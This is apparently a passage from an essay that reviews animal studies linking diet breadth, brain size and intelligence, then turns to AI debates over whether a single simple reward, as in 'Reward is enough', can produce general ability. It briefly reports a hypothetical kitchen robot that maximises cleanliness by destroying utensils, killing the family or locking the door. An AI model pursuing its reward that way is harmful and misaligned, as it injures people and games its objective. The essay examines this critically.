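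It is also debatable how much the two tasks reveal about intelligence. In their favour, primate species with more reports of innovation, tool use and deception in the wild tended to score higher, even after the researchers allowed for how intensively people had studied each species. But psychologists usually reserve "self-control" for turning down a small reward now to get a larger one later. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* distinguishes this from motor self-regulation, which requires only holding back a movement. *The comparative science of "self-control"* objects that MacLean and colleagues' conclusion gives no insight into how self-control evolved. Parrots are good at waiting for larger rewards but did poorly on the cylinder task, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* raises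 the possibility that the task may be at fault.

Later experiments have weakened the result for brain volume. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws* reports that these three members of the crow family matched great apes despite having much smaller brains, and *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports a strong performance by a songbird. MacLean and colleagues had tested very few birds, so their sample could hardly have revealed that birds with small brains can perform this well.

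A reanalysis of their data, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025), found that monkeys and apes were the only group to do better on the A-not-B task than the one-in-three success rate expected from searching the three cups at random. However, the comparison included 14 species of monkeys and apes but only three bird species and one rodent species, so it could easily have missed ability in the smaller groups.

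The link between diet and self-control also does not always hold within a species. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025) describes an experiment in which common pheasants that did poorly on the cylinder task and similar tasks ate a wider range of foods than better performers. Perhaps birds with less self-control also try more foods, in which case a broad diet can result from impulsiveness as well as from intelligence.

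### Diet and brain size in primates

Testing live animals is slow, so most researchers compare diet with brain size instead. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) found 44 comparative studies of primate brain size. DeCasien (2017) describes one of the best known in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. She, James Higham and Scott Williams compared more species than earlier researchers had. After accounting for body size and ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters. Neither group size nor mating system explained the differences in brain size.

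DeCasien suggests that fruit is hard to find because it ripens in different places at different times, and that animals often have to extract it from a protective skin. Fruit also provides more energy than leaves, which would help an animal support a large brain.

This finding is about the type of diet, not its breadth. A monkey that ate only figs would be a fruit-eater with a very narrow diet, while one that ate mostly leaves, with some bark, flowers and seeds, would be a leaf-eater with a broader diet. MacLean and colleagues measured both properties and found that breadth predicted self-control but the percentage of fruit did not. The two studies therefore don't confirm each other, although both link diet to something that resembles intelligence.

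Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, examined how much such results depend on the data. They used the same brain measurements and statistical methods to analyse two sets of records on primate behaviour, one compiled by Isler and the other by Charles Nunn and Carel van Schaik. They tested five variables together as predictors of brain volume: home range size, group size, whether a species is active by day, whether it lives on the ground, and whether it mainly eats leaves.

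| Species in the analysis | Predictors of brain volume in Isler's records | Predictors in Nunn and van Schaik's records |
|---|---|---|
| All available species | Home range size, activity by day | Home range size |
| The same species in both | Diet | Home range size |
| No species in common | Diet | None |

Diet thus mattered in one collection but not in the other, even when both covered the same species. One reason is that body mass alone accounted for 77 percent of the variation in brain volume in Isler's records and 73 percent in the other set, which left little for other variables to explain. Adding all five variables raised these figures only to 80 and 75 percent, so a few errors in the field records could change which variable seems to matter.

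Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, used the same data on 40 primate species to test all 63 combinations of six possible predictors of brain size. The percentage of fruit in the diet was a significant predictor of whole-brain size in 26 of the 32 combinations that included it, while the number of females in a group was significant in only four of its 32. When they replaced whole-brain size with neocortex size, fruit was never significant and female group size always was. A researcher who measured whole brains would probably conclude that diet drove the evolution of intelligence, while one who measured the neocortex would credit social life.

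Wartel and colleagues also repeated DeCasien's analysis with updated diet records, and the effect of fruit was no longer statistically significant. When they kept her diet records but changed the brain measurements, group size became significant.

Neither of these critiques tested dietary breadth. Powell and colleagues only separated leaf-eaters from the rest, and Wartel and colleagues used the percentage of fruit in the diet. The critiques therefore don't refute MacLean and colleagues' finding about breadth and self-control, but they are a reason to be cautious about it, because results from 40 or even 100 species were unstable and that finding relied on far fewer.

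More recent work mostly agrees that diet matters but hasn't settled which aspect of it does. *Why big brains?* (2021) found that all the best models of primate brain size included either diet category or dietary breadth, and it also found some support for social explanations. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) concluded that both diet and sociality affect the evolution of primate brain size. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) compared evolutionary changes in brain size and diet. Brain growth beyond what body size would predict tended to occur with more fruit in the diet, but the correlation was 0.415, so fruit explained only about 17 percent of the variation.

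### Why brain size is a weak proxy

Even if researchers come to agree that primates with broader diets have larger brains, it wouldn't follow that those primates are more intelligent. Studies of diet generally adjust brain size for body size, and this adjusted measure predicted performance poorly in MacLean and colleagues' experiments. It was a better predictor among primates alone, but still explained much less of the variation than absolute brain volume.

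Absolute brain volume has a different problem, because large animals have large brains. *Diverging selection on body size* found that diet specialists are unusually common among the smallest 20% and the largest 5% of land mammals. Body size alone could therefore make specialists appear to have smaller or larger brains than generalists, depending on which sizes a sample contains.

Volume also doesn't reflect how a brain is built. Crows can match apes cognitively despite having much smaller brains, partly because their neurons are smaller and more tightly packed. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (2024) argues that researchers should compare specific regions with specific mental operations because whole-brain size is too crude a measure. That seems right, but researchers have such measurements for far fewer species.

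### New foods and new techniques in birds

Ornithologists can avoid some of these problems by studying intelligence in the wild through published sightings. For decades, birdwatchers have sent journals short notes about unusual bird behaviour, such as great tits opening milk bottles. Researchers search the journals for feeding behaviours that observers described as new for the species, and count them for each species. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* describes a later version of the resulting database, with more than 3,800 observations from 204 journals. Raw counts are biased towards birds that people watch often, so analyses of innovation usually correct for this.

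*Ecological generalism and behavioural innovation in birds* (Ducatez, Clavel and Lefebvre, 2015) used 2,339 innovations from 765 species. It separated new foods from new techniques because the two may have different causes. A bird may eat an unfamiliar berry only because it happened to find one, but a bird that opens a milk bottle has found a new way to handle something. Earlier work had also shown that species with larger brains invent more techniques but don't try more new foods.

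| | New foods | New techniques | Brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species with broad diets | More | More | Larger |
| Species with broad habitats | More | No clear difference | No clear difference |

So living in many habitats seems to expose birds to more foods without making them more skilful. Ducatez and colleagues suggest that these birds have more chances to find new foods or are more opportunistic. This counts against any rule that a wider range requires more intelligence.

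The result for diet supports such a rule better. Part of it is circular, since a species that keeps trying new foods will end up eating more kinds of food. The link between diet breadth and new techniques is less circular, because a bird can invent a new way of getting a food it already eats. As with the primates, a broad diet could be either a cause or an effect of better cognition.

Results differ in other samples of birds. Among 193 North American species, innovation rate rose with breadth of habitat but not with breadth of diet. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no correlation between brain size and either kind of innovation in 144 species that people had introduced to new regions. The second result comes from simple correlations in an unusual group of birds, many of which are good at coping with new places, so it doesn't overturn the worldwide pattern, but it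 does suggest that the pattern isn't strong enough to appear in every sample.

Innovation might also reflect a narrower skill rather than general intelligence. McGill University's *A model for the evolution of intelligence* describes experiments by Jean-Nicolas Audet, Louis Lefebvre and others on 203 birds from 15 species. Birds from innovative, large-brained species were better at removing obstacles, such as the lid of a food container. Two other cognitive traits the team tested were not correlated with innovation in the wild. If innovative birds had higher general intelligence, we would expect them to do better on those tests too.

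Even skill at opening lids may depend partly on temperament. *Persistence associated with extractive foraging explains variation in innovation in Darwin's finches* attributes differences in innovation between finches to persistence, which is useful to birds that dig or prise out their food. A finch that pecks at a lid for ten minutes will open it more often than an equally intelligent finch that gives up after one minute.

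### Do the tests favour generalists?

Boldness, like persistence, can make a generalist look more intelligent than it is. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (2025) compared 136 bird species and found that those with narrower diets were warier of new things. *Innovation across 13 ungulate species* found that hoofed animals that solved a new problem were less afraid of novelty. Almost every test of animal intelligence requires an animal to approach a strange object, so specialists may fail because they are wary, even if they could learn the task.

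Kashetsky, Raine and Forrest (2025) ran into this problem with wild bees in *Cognitive tasks could be biased towards generalists*. Specialist bees collect pollen from a single genus or family of plants, while generalists visit several families. The researchers put each bee in a small tube with a blue and a yellow paper strip. One was wet with sugar solution and the other with salt water, and the bee had seven trials to learn which colour meant sugar. In a final test, both strips held plain water.

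So few specialists took part that the researchers added data from an earlier experiment, for a total of 240 bees. Barely half of these ever drank from a strip. The final test included 51 generalists but only three specialists, too few to analyse. During the training trials, specialists and generalists did not differ in accuracy or speed, but specialists became less willing to take part as the trials went on.

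Neither group became more accurate during training, so the task may not have measured colour learning in either of them, and we can't conclude that they learn equally well. The more useful result is that specialists stopped cooperating sooner. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, a low score may reflect a lack of interest rather than a lack of ability. Kashetsky and colleagues suggest using the specialists' own host flowers in future tests, which would keep the bees interested but make it harder to compare species.

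They also cite evidence that specialist bees have larger brains for their body size than generalists, whereas Ducatez and colleagues found the opposite pattern in birds. A specialist bee may need to tell its host plant from similar flowers and find its way to plants that are far apart.

### Skilled specialists and unremarkable generalists

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* are perhaps the most striking exception to the idea that specialists are inflexible. They prefer to eat other spiders, and their brains would fit on the head of a pin. Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson let them look from a raised platform at some prey and two routes, only one of which led to the prey. To reach either route, the spiders had to climb down and lose sight of the prey. They chose the correct route more often than chance, so they had apparently picked it in advance and remembered it.

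*Portia* also varies its tactics. When it enters another spider's web, it plucks the silk in many rhythms. If one draws the owner closer, *Portia* repeats it, and if the owner stops responding, *Portia* tries others. In another experiment, Jackson and colleagues put *Portia* on an island in a tray of water, where it could try to escape by leaping or swimming. The researchers decided in advance which method would bring the spider closer to the edge. Spiders tended to repeat a method that had worked and to switch after a failure. This is a modest kind of learning, but it shows that *Portia* also uses trial and error outside hunting.

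*Portia*'s diet of spiders is narrow, but catching them poses very varied problems. Its prey differ in their webs, eyesight and venom, and some will eat *Portia* if it makes a mistake. *Portia* is closer to the koala than to the rat in the number of foods it eats, but probably closer to the rat in the number of problems it has to solve.

Clark's nutcracker, a relative of crows that lives in the mountains of western North America, depends heavily on pine seeds. It buries tens of thousands of them in thousands of places each autumn and finds them again months later. In 1995, Deborah Olson and colleagues compared its memory with that of three species of jay. The nutcrackers could remember the location of a signal over longer delays than the jays could, but had no such advantage in remembering its colour. Their exceptional memory therefore seems to be mostly for places, as we would expect if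 narrow needs produce narrow abilities. But the nutcracker is not unintelligent, since its memory for colour was not unusually poor.

Some generalists show no sign of exceptional intelligence. The Virginia opossum eats fruit, insects, eggs, carrion and rubbish, much as a raccoon does, but a raccoon of similar weight has a brain several times larger. Starlings live in many habitats and eat many foods, yet Mennechez (2006), in *Effect of urbanisation on habitat generalists*, found that those nesting in a town centre brought their chicks too little food and raised fewer young. Some species more specialised than starlings bred successfully in towns by finding new things to eat. A varied diet doesn't always require new techniques, as when an opossum eats a fallen apple, whereas *Portia* may have to work out a new rhythm when it enters another web.

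## Why might evolution pair narrow needs with limited intelligence?

The link between broad diets and problem-solving is patchy, but it appears in enough primates and birds to need an explanation. A varied environment might favour both broad needs and intelligence. Large brains might use so much energy that they evolve only in animals with enough uses for them. Or having many needs might itself create problems that reward intelligence. All of these could be true at once, but they have different implications for an engineer building a machine with a single goal. If varied environments explain the link, the machine could be as intelligent with one goal as with ten, but if the needs themselves explain it, the machine might lack something that makes other agents intelligent.

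### Varied environments

In *Naturalism and teleology*, a book chapter first published in 1996, Godfrey-Smith (2012) proposed that animals have cognition because it helps them cope with complex environments. He called this the environmental complexity thesis. An environment is complex for an animal if it varies in ways that affect what the animal should do.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny developed this idea in his 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World*. As Spurrett (2015) describes it in *The Natural History of Desire*, Sterelny starts with the simplest kind of control, in which one cue triggers one response. A cockroach, for example, runs when hairs on its head detect a gust of air. This works well as long as gusts usually come from predators, but other species can exploit such simple rules. Some predators imitate the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, then eat the fireflies that approach.

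When single cues are unreliable, selection may favour animals that combine several. Reed warblers use an egg's size, colour, shape and time of appearance to judge whether it is a cuckoo's, along with whether they have recently seen a cuckoo near the nest. They need better judgement because cuckoos deceive them, not because they have more needs than other birds. Selection may also favour animals that can respond to the same situation in different ways. Sterelny thinks that these two abilities together produce something like beliefs, which keep track of the world without being tied to one action.

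If varied environments also lead species to use more foods and habitats, breadth and intelligence will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose each species' goal breadth equals the complexity of its environment plus random noise, and its intelligence equals the same complexity plus independent random noise. Complexity and the two noise terms each have a variance of 1. Breadth and intelligence then each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1 because they share only complexity. Their correlation is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. A species whose breadth is 2 units above average will typically be 1 unit above average in intelligence. But broadening a species' goals without changing its environment would not change its intelligence.

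Other causes could produce the same correlation. For example, intelligence might equal half of breadth, plus independent noise with a variance of 1.5. Breadth and intelligence would again have variances of 2 and a correlation of 0.5, but broadening a species' goals would now make it more intelligent.

| Cause of the 0.5 correlation | Result of adding 2 to breadth | Result of adding 2 to intelligence |
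|---|---|---|
| Complex environments increase both | Intelligence stays the same | Breadth stays the same |
| Broad goals increase intelligence | Intelligence rises by 1 | Breadth stays the same |
| Intelligence broadens goals | Intelligence stays the same | Breadth rises by 1 |

Biologists could learn more by comparing species whose environments are equally complex. If complexity were the only cause, the correlation would disappear among these species. But nobody can measure complexity without considering what an animal needs. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, stresses that the variation in an environment has to matter to the organism. A forest with eighty kinds of fruit is complex for a monkey that eats fruit but not for a beetle that eats only one kind of bark. An animal's needs partly determine how complex its environment is, so the first two rows of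 the table overlap.

Variation also doesn't guarantee that intelligence will evolve. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, modelled a jellyfish that can either swim fast all the time to avoid predators or use touch to decide when to slow down. Using touch saves energy when the jellyfish correctly slows down but is dangerous when it misses a predator. The sense of touch will spread if:

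energy saved × chance of slowing when safe − harm × chance of slowing when in danger > cost of the sensor

Suppose the energy saved is 5 and the harm is 10, both already adjusted for how often predators are present, and the sensor is right 84 percent of the time whether or not there is a predator. Touch is then worth 0.84 × 5 − 0.16 × 10 = 2.6, so it will spread if the sensor requires less energy than that. If predators become deadlier and the harm rises to 30, touch is worth −0.6, and the jellyfish would do better to swim fast all the time, unless it began to flee more readily. But a jellyfish whose sensor was already right 98 percent of the time would still gain 4.3. Turner and colleagues similarly found that the same change in the environment can eliminate cognition in one lineage and favour better cognition in another.

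Their model covers only very basic cognition, and they assumed that the animals do not learn. Still, the jellyfish has the same needs throughout, to save energy and avoid being eaten. It can evolve better senses without gaining new needs, and whether it does depends on how harmful its mistakes are and how well it can avoid them.

### The cost of brain tissue

An adult human's brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 to 25 percent of the body's energy at rest, according to Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*. In young animals, the brain sometimes uses more than half of the energy they take in. The brain also needs a continuous supply of energy. During starvation, the body can make fuel for the brain from fat, but this fuel meets only 60 to 70 percent of the brain's energy needs.

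Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik argued in *The Expensive Brain* (2009) that a species can sustain a larger brain only if it takes in more energy or uses less for something else, such as digestion, movement, growth or reproduction. They found that mammals with relatively large brains have fewer young per year, although some carnivores avoid this reduction because other group members help to feed the young. Heldstab and colleagues describe a study of 1,104 mammal species in which hibernators had relatively smaller brains than their non-hibernating relatives. They also report that migratory birds have smaller brains than sedentary ones, and that the farther a species migrates, the smaller its brain. Researchers have found a trade-off between brain and gut in some fish, frogs and toads, but little sign of one in birds or mammals.

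The energy that brains need limits their growth in all species, so it doesn't by itself explain why intelligence would be rarer in species with narrow needs. It might explain this if a brain's benefits add up across its uses. Suppose that some extra brain tissue uses 10 kilocalories a day and helps an animal find another 4 kilocalories a day of each kind of food it eats. An animal that eats one food would lose 6 kilocalories a day, while an animal that eats four would gain 6.

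This explanation depends on the same tissue being useful for all four foods. If each food required its own specialised circuit, the energy used by the tissue would rise along with the energy gained, and eating more foods would be no advantage. The explanation therefore applies to general abilities such as learning and memory, not to narrow skills. It also allows for intelligent specialists. If a single food were so hard to get that the extra tissue brought in another 15 kilocalories, an animal that ate only that food would have a net gain of 5. The jumping spider *Portia* might be in roughly this position.

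The quality of a species' food might matter more for brain size than its variety. The larger brains of fruit-eating primates fit this idea, and Heldstab and colleagues report a similar pattern in bats, rodents and other mammals that eat richer foods such as fruit, insects or meat. A koala might have a small brain because leaves provide little energy. If so, it would have a small brain even if it ate leaves from fifty kinds of tree. Other requirements for a large brain have even less to do with an animal's goals. The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring* reports that the lineages with the largest brains for their body size are those that keep their bodies warm and produce large young.

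The energy a brain uses also complicates the environmental complexity thesis. Amphibians and mammals tend to have smaller brains in highly seasonal habitats, where food is periodically too scarce to support a large one. Heldstab and colleagues give Bornean orangutans, which go through long periods of scarcity between fruiting seasons, as one example. Yet seasons also make an environment more varied, and one hypothesis is that large brains evolved to help animals find other foods in lean months. A varied environment can therefore make intelligence more useful but also harder to sustain.

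### Choosing between needs

Spurrett gives a reason to think that intelligence is more useful to an animal with many needs. Actions use energy, take time and carry risk, and they can bring food, water, shelter or mates. An animal has to weigh these different effects against each other. Spurrett argues that this favoured the evolution of preferences, by which he means states that rank the available actions on a common scale and change as the animal's needs change.

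For example, suppose that eating is currently worth 8 units to an animal and drinking is worth 5, but the effort of reaching the food would subtract 6 units and reaching the water only 1. An animal that always attends to its strongest need will go for the food and gain 2 units, while one that compares the net values will drink first and gain 4. A crude rule can go wrong in more ways when an animal has more needs and more possible actions.

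Sterelny doubted that animals need much sophistication to make such choices. Predators and prey often deceive each other, but the parts of one body gain nothing from deceiving each other, so signals such as thirst should be fairly trustworthy. He thought a built-in ranking of drives could often be enough, and that only humans, their extinct relatives and perhaps a few other species plan their actions around preferences. Spurrett replies that there are limits to how reliable internal signals can become, and that an animal able to track the state of the world would benefit from tracking the value of outcomes too.

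Even if Spurrett is right, the intelligence required may be modest. He points out that some reinforcement learning programs choose well between actions without any model of how the world works. They compare the reward they receive with the reward they expected, and use the difference to adjust their future choices. Activity in the dopamine neurons of some animals follows a similar pattern. Spurrett uses these programs to argue that preferences could have evolved before anything like beliefs. If so, an animal could balance many needs without being able to plan or understand its surroundings. He warns, though, that the programs often have an unfair advantage, because a program that learns chess, for instance, usually doesn't have to identify the pieces from an image of the board.

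### Guppies with larger brains

Explanations like these are much easier to invent than to test. Browne's *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, a critical review of Sterelny's book, opens by quoting a dismissal of whole books on the evolution of human cognition as "pure speculation and inventive stories". In experiments on living animals, researchers can at least change one factor and observe the effect.

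In 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported that they had bred guppies for larger and smaller brains. They started with three groups of 75 pairs. Because they could weigh a fish's brain only after killing it, they let each pair breed first. They then started large-brained lines with the offspring of the pairs whose brains were heaviest for their body length, and small-brained lines with the offspring of the pairs whose brains were lightest. After two generations, brains were 9 percent larger in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained lines, although the fish's bodies were no bigger.

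In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) tested learning in fish. They put a card with two symbols at one end of a tank and a card with four at the other, and always put food beside the same number of symbols. They then showed the cards without food and recorded which one each fish swam to first. The symbols varied in size during training but were all the same size in the test, so that the fish had to choose by number. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females.

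The larger brains had disadvantages. Guts in the large-brained lines were 8 percent smaller in females and 20 percent smaller in males, and the fish produced fewer offspring. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) later found that large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks.

Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the test had measured learning. Large-brained females might have been hungrier, for example, and so practiced finding the food more, or they might have preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that every fish had eaten each day, that untrained fish from the same lines showed no such preference, and that large-brained females had been no more eager than small-brained ones to eat an unfamiliar food. However, their evidence on appetite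 is fairly weak. In the 2015 experiment, large-brained females ate an average of 46.7 pellets per meal and small-brained females ate 37.4. The amounts varied so much that the difference could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate real one.

Later tests had mixed results. Male guppies are hard to motivate with food, so Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) put a female at the end of a maze. They found that large-brained males learned the route faster, as reported in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports no link between brain size and how females learned when the researchers repeatedly switched which choice earned a reward. Larger brains seem to have improved some kinds of learning, which is not the same as general intelligence. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who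 helped develop the idea of a trade-off between brain and gut, told National Geographic in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the conclusion to other species.

Even so, the researchers improved at least some kinds of learning within a few generations without selecting for additional needs or giving the fish more varied surroundings. This is evidence that animals can become more intelligent without first acquiring broader goals, although the improvement was small and guppies already had several drives.

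The researchers measured the fish's appetite, but not whether large-brained fish would accept more kinds of food or learn to value more things, so the experiment doesn't show that the fish's goals stayed the same. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, found that large-brained fish also had more "proactive" (bold and exploratory) personalities. The strength of some motivations may therefore have changed along with learning.

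Breeding animals for larger brains also can't show whether broad goals cause intelligence. Raising intelligence directly should leave goals unchanged if broad goals cause intelligence, but also if a complex environment causes both. A better test would be to breed animals for an additional need, keep their surroundings the same, and see whether their descendants learn better. Prairie and montane voles offer a rough natural comparison, since they differ in their attachment to mates but not obviously in intelligence.

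### Animals that lost nervous tissue

Some lineages have evolved in the opposite direction. *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems* lists only two groups of animals that completely lost their nervous systems, and both are parasites. Myxozoans are microscopic relatives of jellyfish that live in fish and other hosts. Rhizocephalans, relatives of barnacles that grow inside crabs and similar animals, lack a nervous system as adults.

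Even these cases are somewhat uncertain. *A myxozoan genome reveals mosaic evolution in a parasitic cnidarian* found no evidence of ordinary nerves in one myxozoan species, but it identified five genes associated with the receiving side of synapses, the junctions between neurons, so the species might have a miniature nervous system. *Dicyemida and Orthonectida* raises similar doubts about dicyemids, tiny parasites that biologists have traditionally thought lost both nerves and muscles.

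*Comparative neuroanatomy suggests repeated reduction of neuroarchitectural complexity in Annelida* notes that biologists commonly attribute simpler nervous systems to a narrower niche in a monotonous environment and to the loss of mobility. That fits a link between narrow needs and low intelligence, but when animals evolve into parasites, their needs, surroundings, movement and often size all change together, so it is hard to tell which change simplified the nervous system.

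Ordinary barnacles offer limited evidence: they seem to lose neurons mainly because they have fewer uses for them, and much less because they have fewer needs. A barnacle larva swims about looking for a place to settle, and has a more elaborate central nervous system than the adult. After it settles, part of this system degenerates, and adults of one large species have only about 200 neurons. An adult barnacle still has to feed, mate and protect itself, but it no longer has to decide where to go. By contrast, parasitic wasps kept their brains even as some species became extremely small, and the females still have to find hosts for their eggs.

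### When the designer pays

An animal's brain runs on energy from what the animal eats or what its parents provide, and a larger brain tends to disappear from a population if it leads to fewer surviving offspring. Artificial agents don't have to obtain their own electricity. DeepMind paid for AlphaGo's computation, although winning at Go did nothing to power the computers. An engineer who wants the result can supply extra computation even when it uses more than it returns towards the agent's goal. The guppies were partly in this position, because the researchers fed them and chose which ones would breed. The researchers could therefore maintain the large-brained lines even though these fish produced fewer young.

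Engineers often choose a narrow system because it is cheaper. But they weigh its cost against the value of the agent's work, which needn't depend on how many goals it has. A company that could earn a lot from better weather forecasts might pay for a huge amount of computation, even if the machine's only goal was to forecast accurately.

Designers can also vary an agent's surroundings while keeping its goal fixed. If animals evolved intelligence mainly because their environments varied, having a single goal should not prevent an artificial agent from becoming intelligent. The argument from competing needs is harder to dismiss, because an agent with one final goal never has to balance needs such as hunger and thirst. But it may face similar choices between instrumental goals. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips still has to divide its time between finding wire, repairing its tools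 and saving power, and it has to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each, much as an animal does with eating and drinking.

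## Can one simple reward produce general ability?

A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips still needs many skills. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to intelligence as a whole. It proposes that every ability we associate with intelligence could develop because it helps an agent earn reward. If so, an agent with one very simple reward could become generally intelligent, provided its surroundings were complex enough to require it.

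### Squirrels and pebbles

Their first example is a squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, pick them out of leaves or snow, decide where to bury them and remember the places later. Bluffing also helps, because it keeps rivals from learning where the nuts are. A single reward therefore calls for perception, planning, memory and social skill.

Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward may matter little. For example, an agent might earn one point for each round pebble it collects. It could start by walking along a beach, but it would collect more if it understood how tides move pebbles, and more still if it could invent machines or set up a company. Their view contradicts the production claim that training for a simple goal tends not to yield high intelligence.

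Silver and colleagues argue that an agent could learn language while earning reward only for food, because talking to others would help it to eat. The proposal would be trivial if designers could instead pick a reward to suit each ability, such as one for correct translations. They also argue that a single reward could produce generality, because a fruit-eating animal may get injured, live through a drought or meet a new competitor, and it can cope only by applying what it learned in other situations. One long life in a complicated world could therefore substitute for the many separate environments in Legg and Hutter's measure.

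"Reward is enough" makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that an agent that maximises reward will have whatever abilities its environment demands. The second is a conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents will in practice learn these abilities by trial and error. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that someone could construct an environment in which learning fails.

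The claim about maximisation is true almost by definition, because an agent that lacks an ability it needs isn't maximising its reward. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the proposal "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticises it for repeating assertions instead of giving specific evidence. The squirrel is weak evidence for the conjecture about learning. Real squirrels are born with fear, thirst and an interest in mates as well as hunger, so nobody knows what a squirrel with hunger alone would learn. *E. coli* also lives in the natural world, and it searches for sugar with a memory of only a few seconds. A cleverer bacterium might find more sugar, but *E. coli* already finds enough to survive. A complex world is therefore not enough to produce general ability. The agent also needs the capacity to learn and a way of improving that doesn't stall at a simple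 solution.

### Possible, or merely inefficient?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding an agent with a separate number for each objective instead of a single number. They accept that a single number could be enough for knowledge, learning, imitation and the basic use of language. But they argue that sophisticated uses of language, such as persuading a friend while keeping the friend's trust, are far more likely to come from weighing several objectives.

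Silver and colleagues had noted that one number can combine several objectives in a weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues answer that some good compromises never win under any weighted sum. For example, a delivery robot might have three routes to choose from:

| Route | Speed | Safety | Weighted sum, if speed has weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Footpath | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
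| Side streets | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For any w, either the motorway or the footpath scores at least 5, so the robot never takes the side streets. However, it would take them if the reward were the lower of the two scores, which is also a single number. The example is therefore evidence only against weighted sums, not against all single-number rewards.

Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, such as a rule that any gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. No single number can represent this rule if both quantities vary continuously. But if a robot measures safety in a hundred steps, a designer can make each step add more reward than the whole range of speeds. This limit seems unlikely to matter much for real machines, which measure everything with finite precision.

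Their better arguments are about efficiency. An agent that tracks food and water separately can switch to water immediately if food stops mattering, whereas an agent that has only ever seen the total has to learn again. Splitting one reward into several related ones can also speed up learning. Vamplew and colleagues grant that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal rewards, much as natural selection gave animals several drives, but they reply that designing the objectives explicitly is more practical. That may be good engineering advice, but they still accept that one reward could in principle be enough.

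Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticises another example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. Silver and colleagues suggest that the robot would learn to predict messes from conversation and to encourage children to be tidy. Glukhov says it might instead destroy the utensils and kill the family. To prevent this, a designer would have to add constraints, and possibly more whenever a new pet or toddler arrived. He thinks it absurd to expect the robot to learn by trial and error that it must not kill.

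This objection is mainly about safety and the harm mistakes can do, because a robot that could get rid of a family would be fairly intelligent. But a variation is a problem for the conjecture. If the robot could keep the kitchen clean by locking the door, it would never need to understand conversation. A reward encourages only the abilities needed for the easiest way of earning it. Similarly, koalas can satisfy their hunger without outwitting anything.

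Glukhov also argues that a single reward can't explain human behaviour. Crime, for instance, persists even where other ways of making a living pay better. This shows that criminals don't maximise income, though they might be maximising something else. But a reward flexible enough to fit every choice a person makes would no longer be simple.

### Champions at one game

Game-playing programs were the main practical evidence in 2021, and they remain the clearest cases of skill from a simple reward. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, receives a reward of 0 for each move until the game ends, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned to play Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi far better than any human. Silver and colleagues stress that Go programmers had once treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, while AlphaZero learned them all together from its wins and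 losses. Its successor, MuZero, reached a similar standard without being given the rules. It also learned 57 Atari video games, using rewards from the score.

But DeepMind trained a new player for each game. The AlphaZero network that mastered chess cannot play Go, or even accept a Go board as input. A general training method produced narrow agents. This doesn't contradict Silver and colleagues, since winning at chess only requires an agent to play chess. But narrow agents can't confirm that one reward leads to general intelligence.

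Their skill can also be less complete than their results suggest. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that had learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker. Its most effective trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones, then surround it. KataGo did not seem to detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help during play. Researchers later trained Go programs to resist such attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat them.

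A likely reason is that KataGo practised mostly against itself. Such rings rarely form in those games, so it had little need to understand them to win. If so, even within one game, KataGo learned from a simple reward only what it needed to beat its usual opponents.

### Hide-and-seek and Minecraft

Opponents can also push agents to learn more. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 point while the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost points for straying too far from the play area but earned nothing directly for touching objects or exploring, according to OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*.

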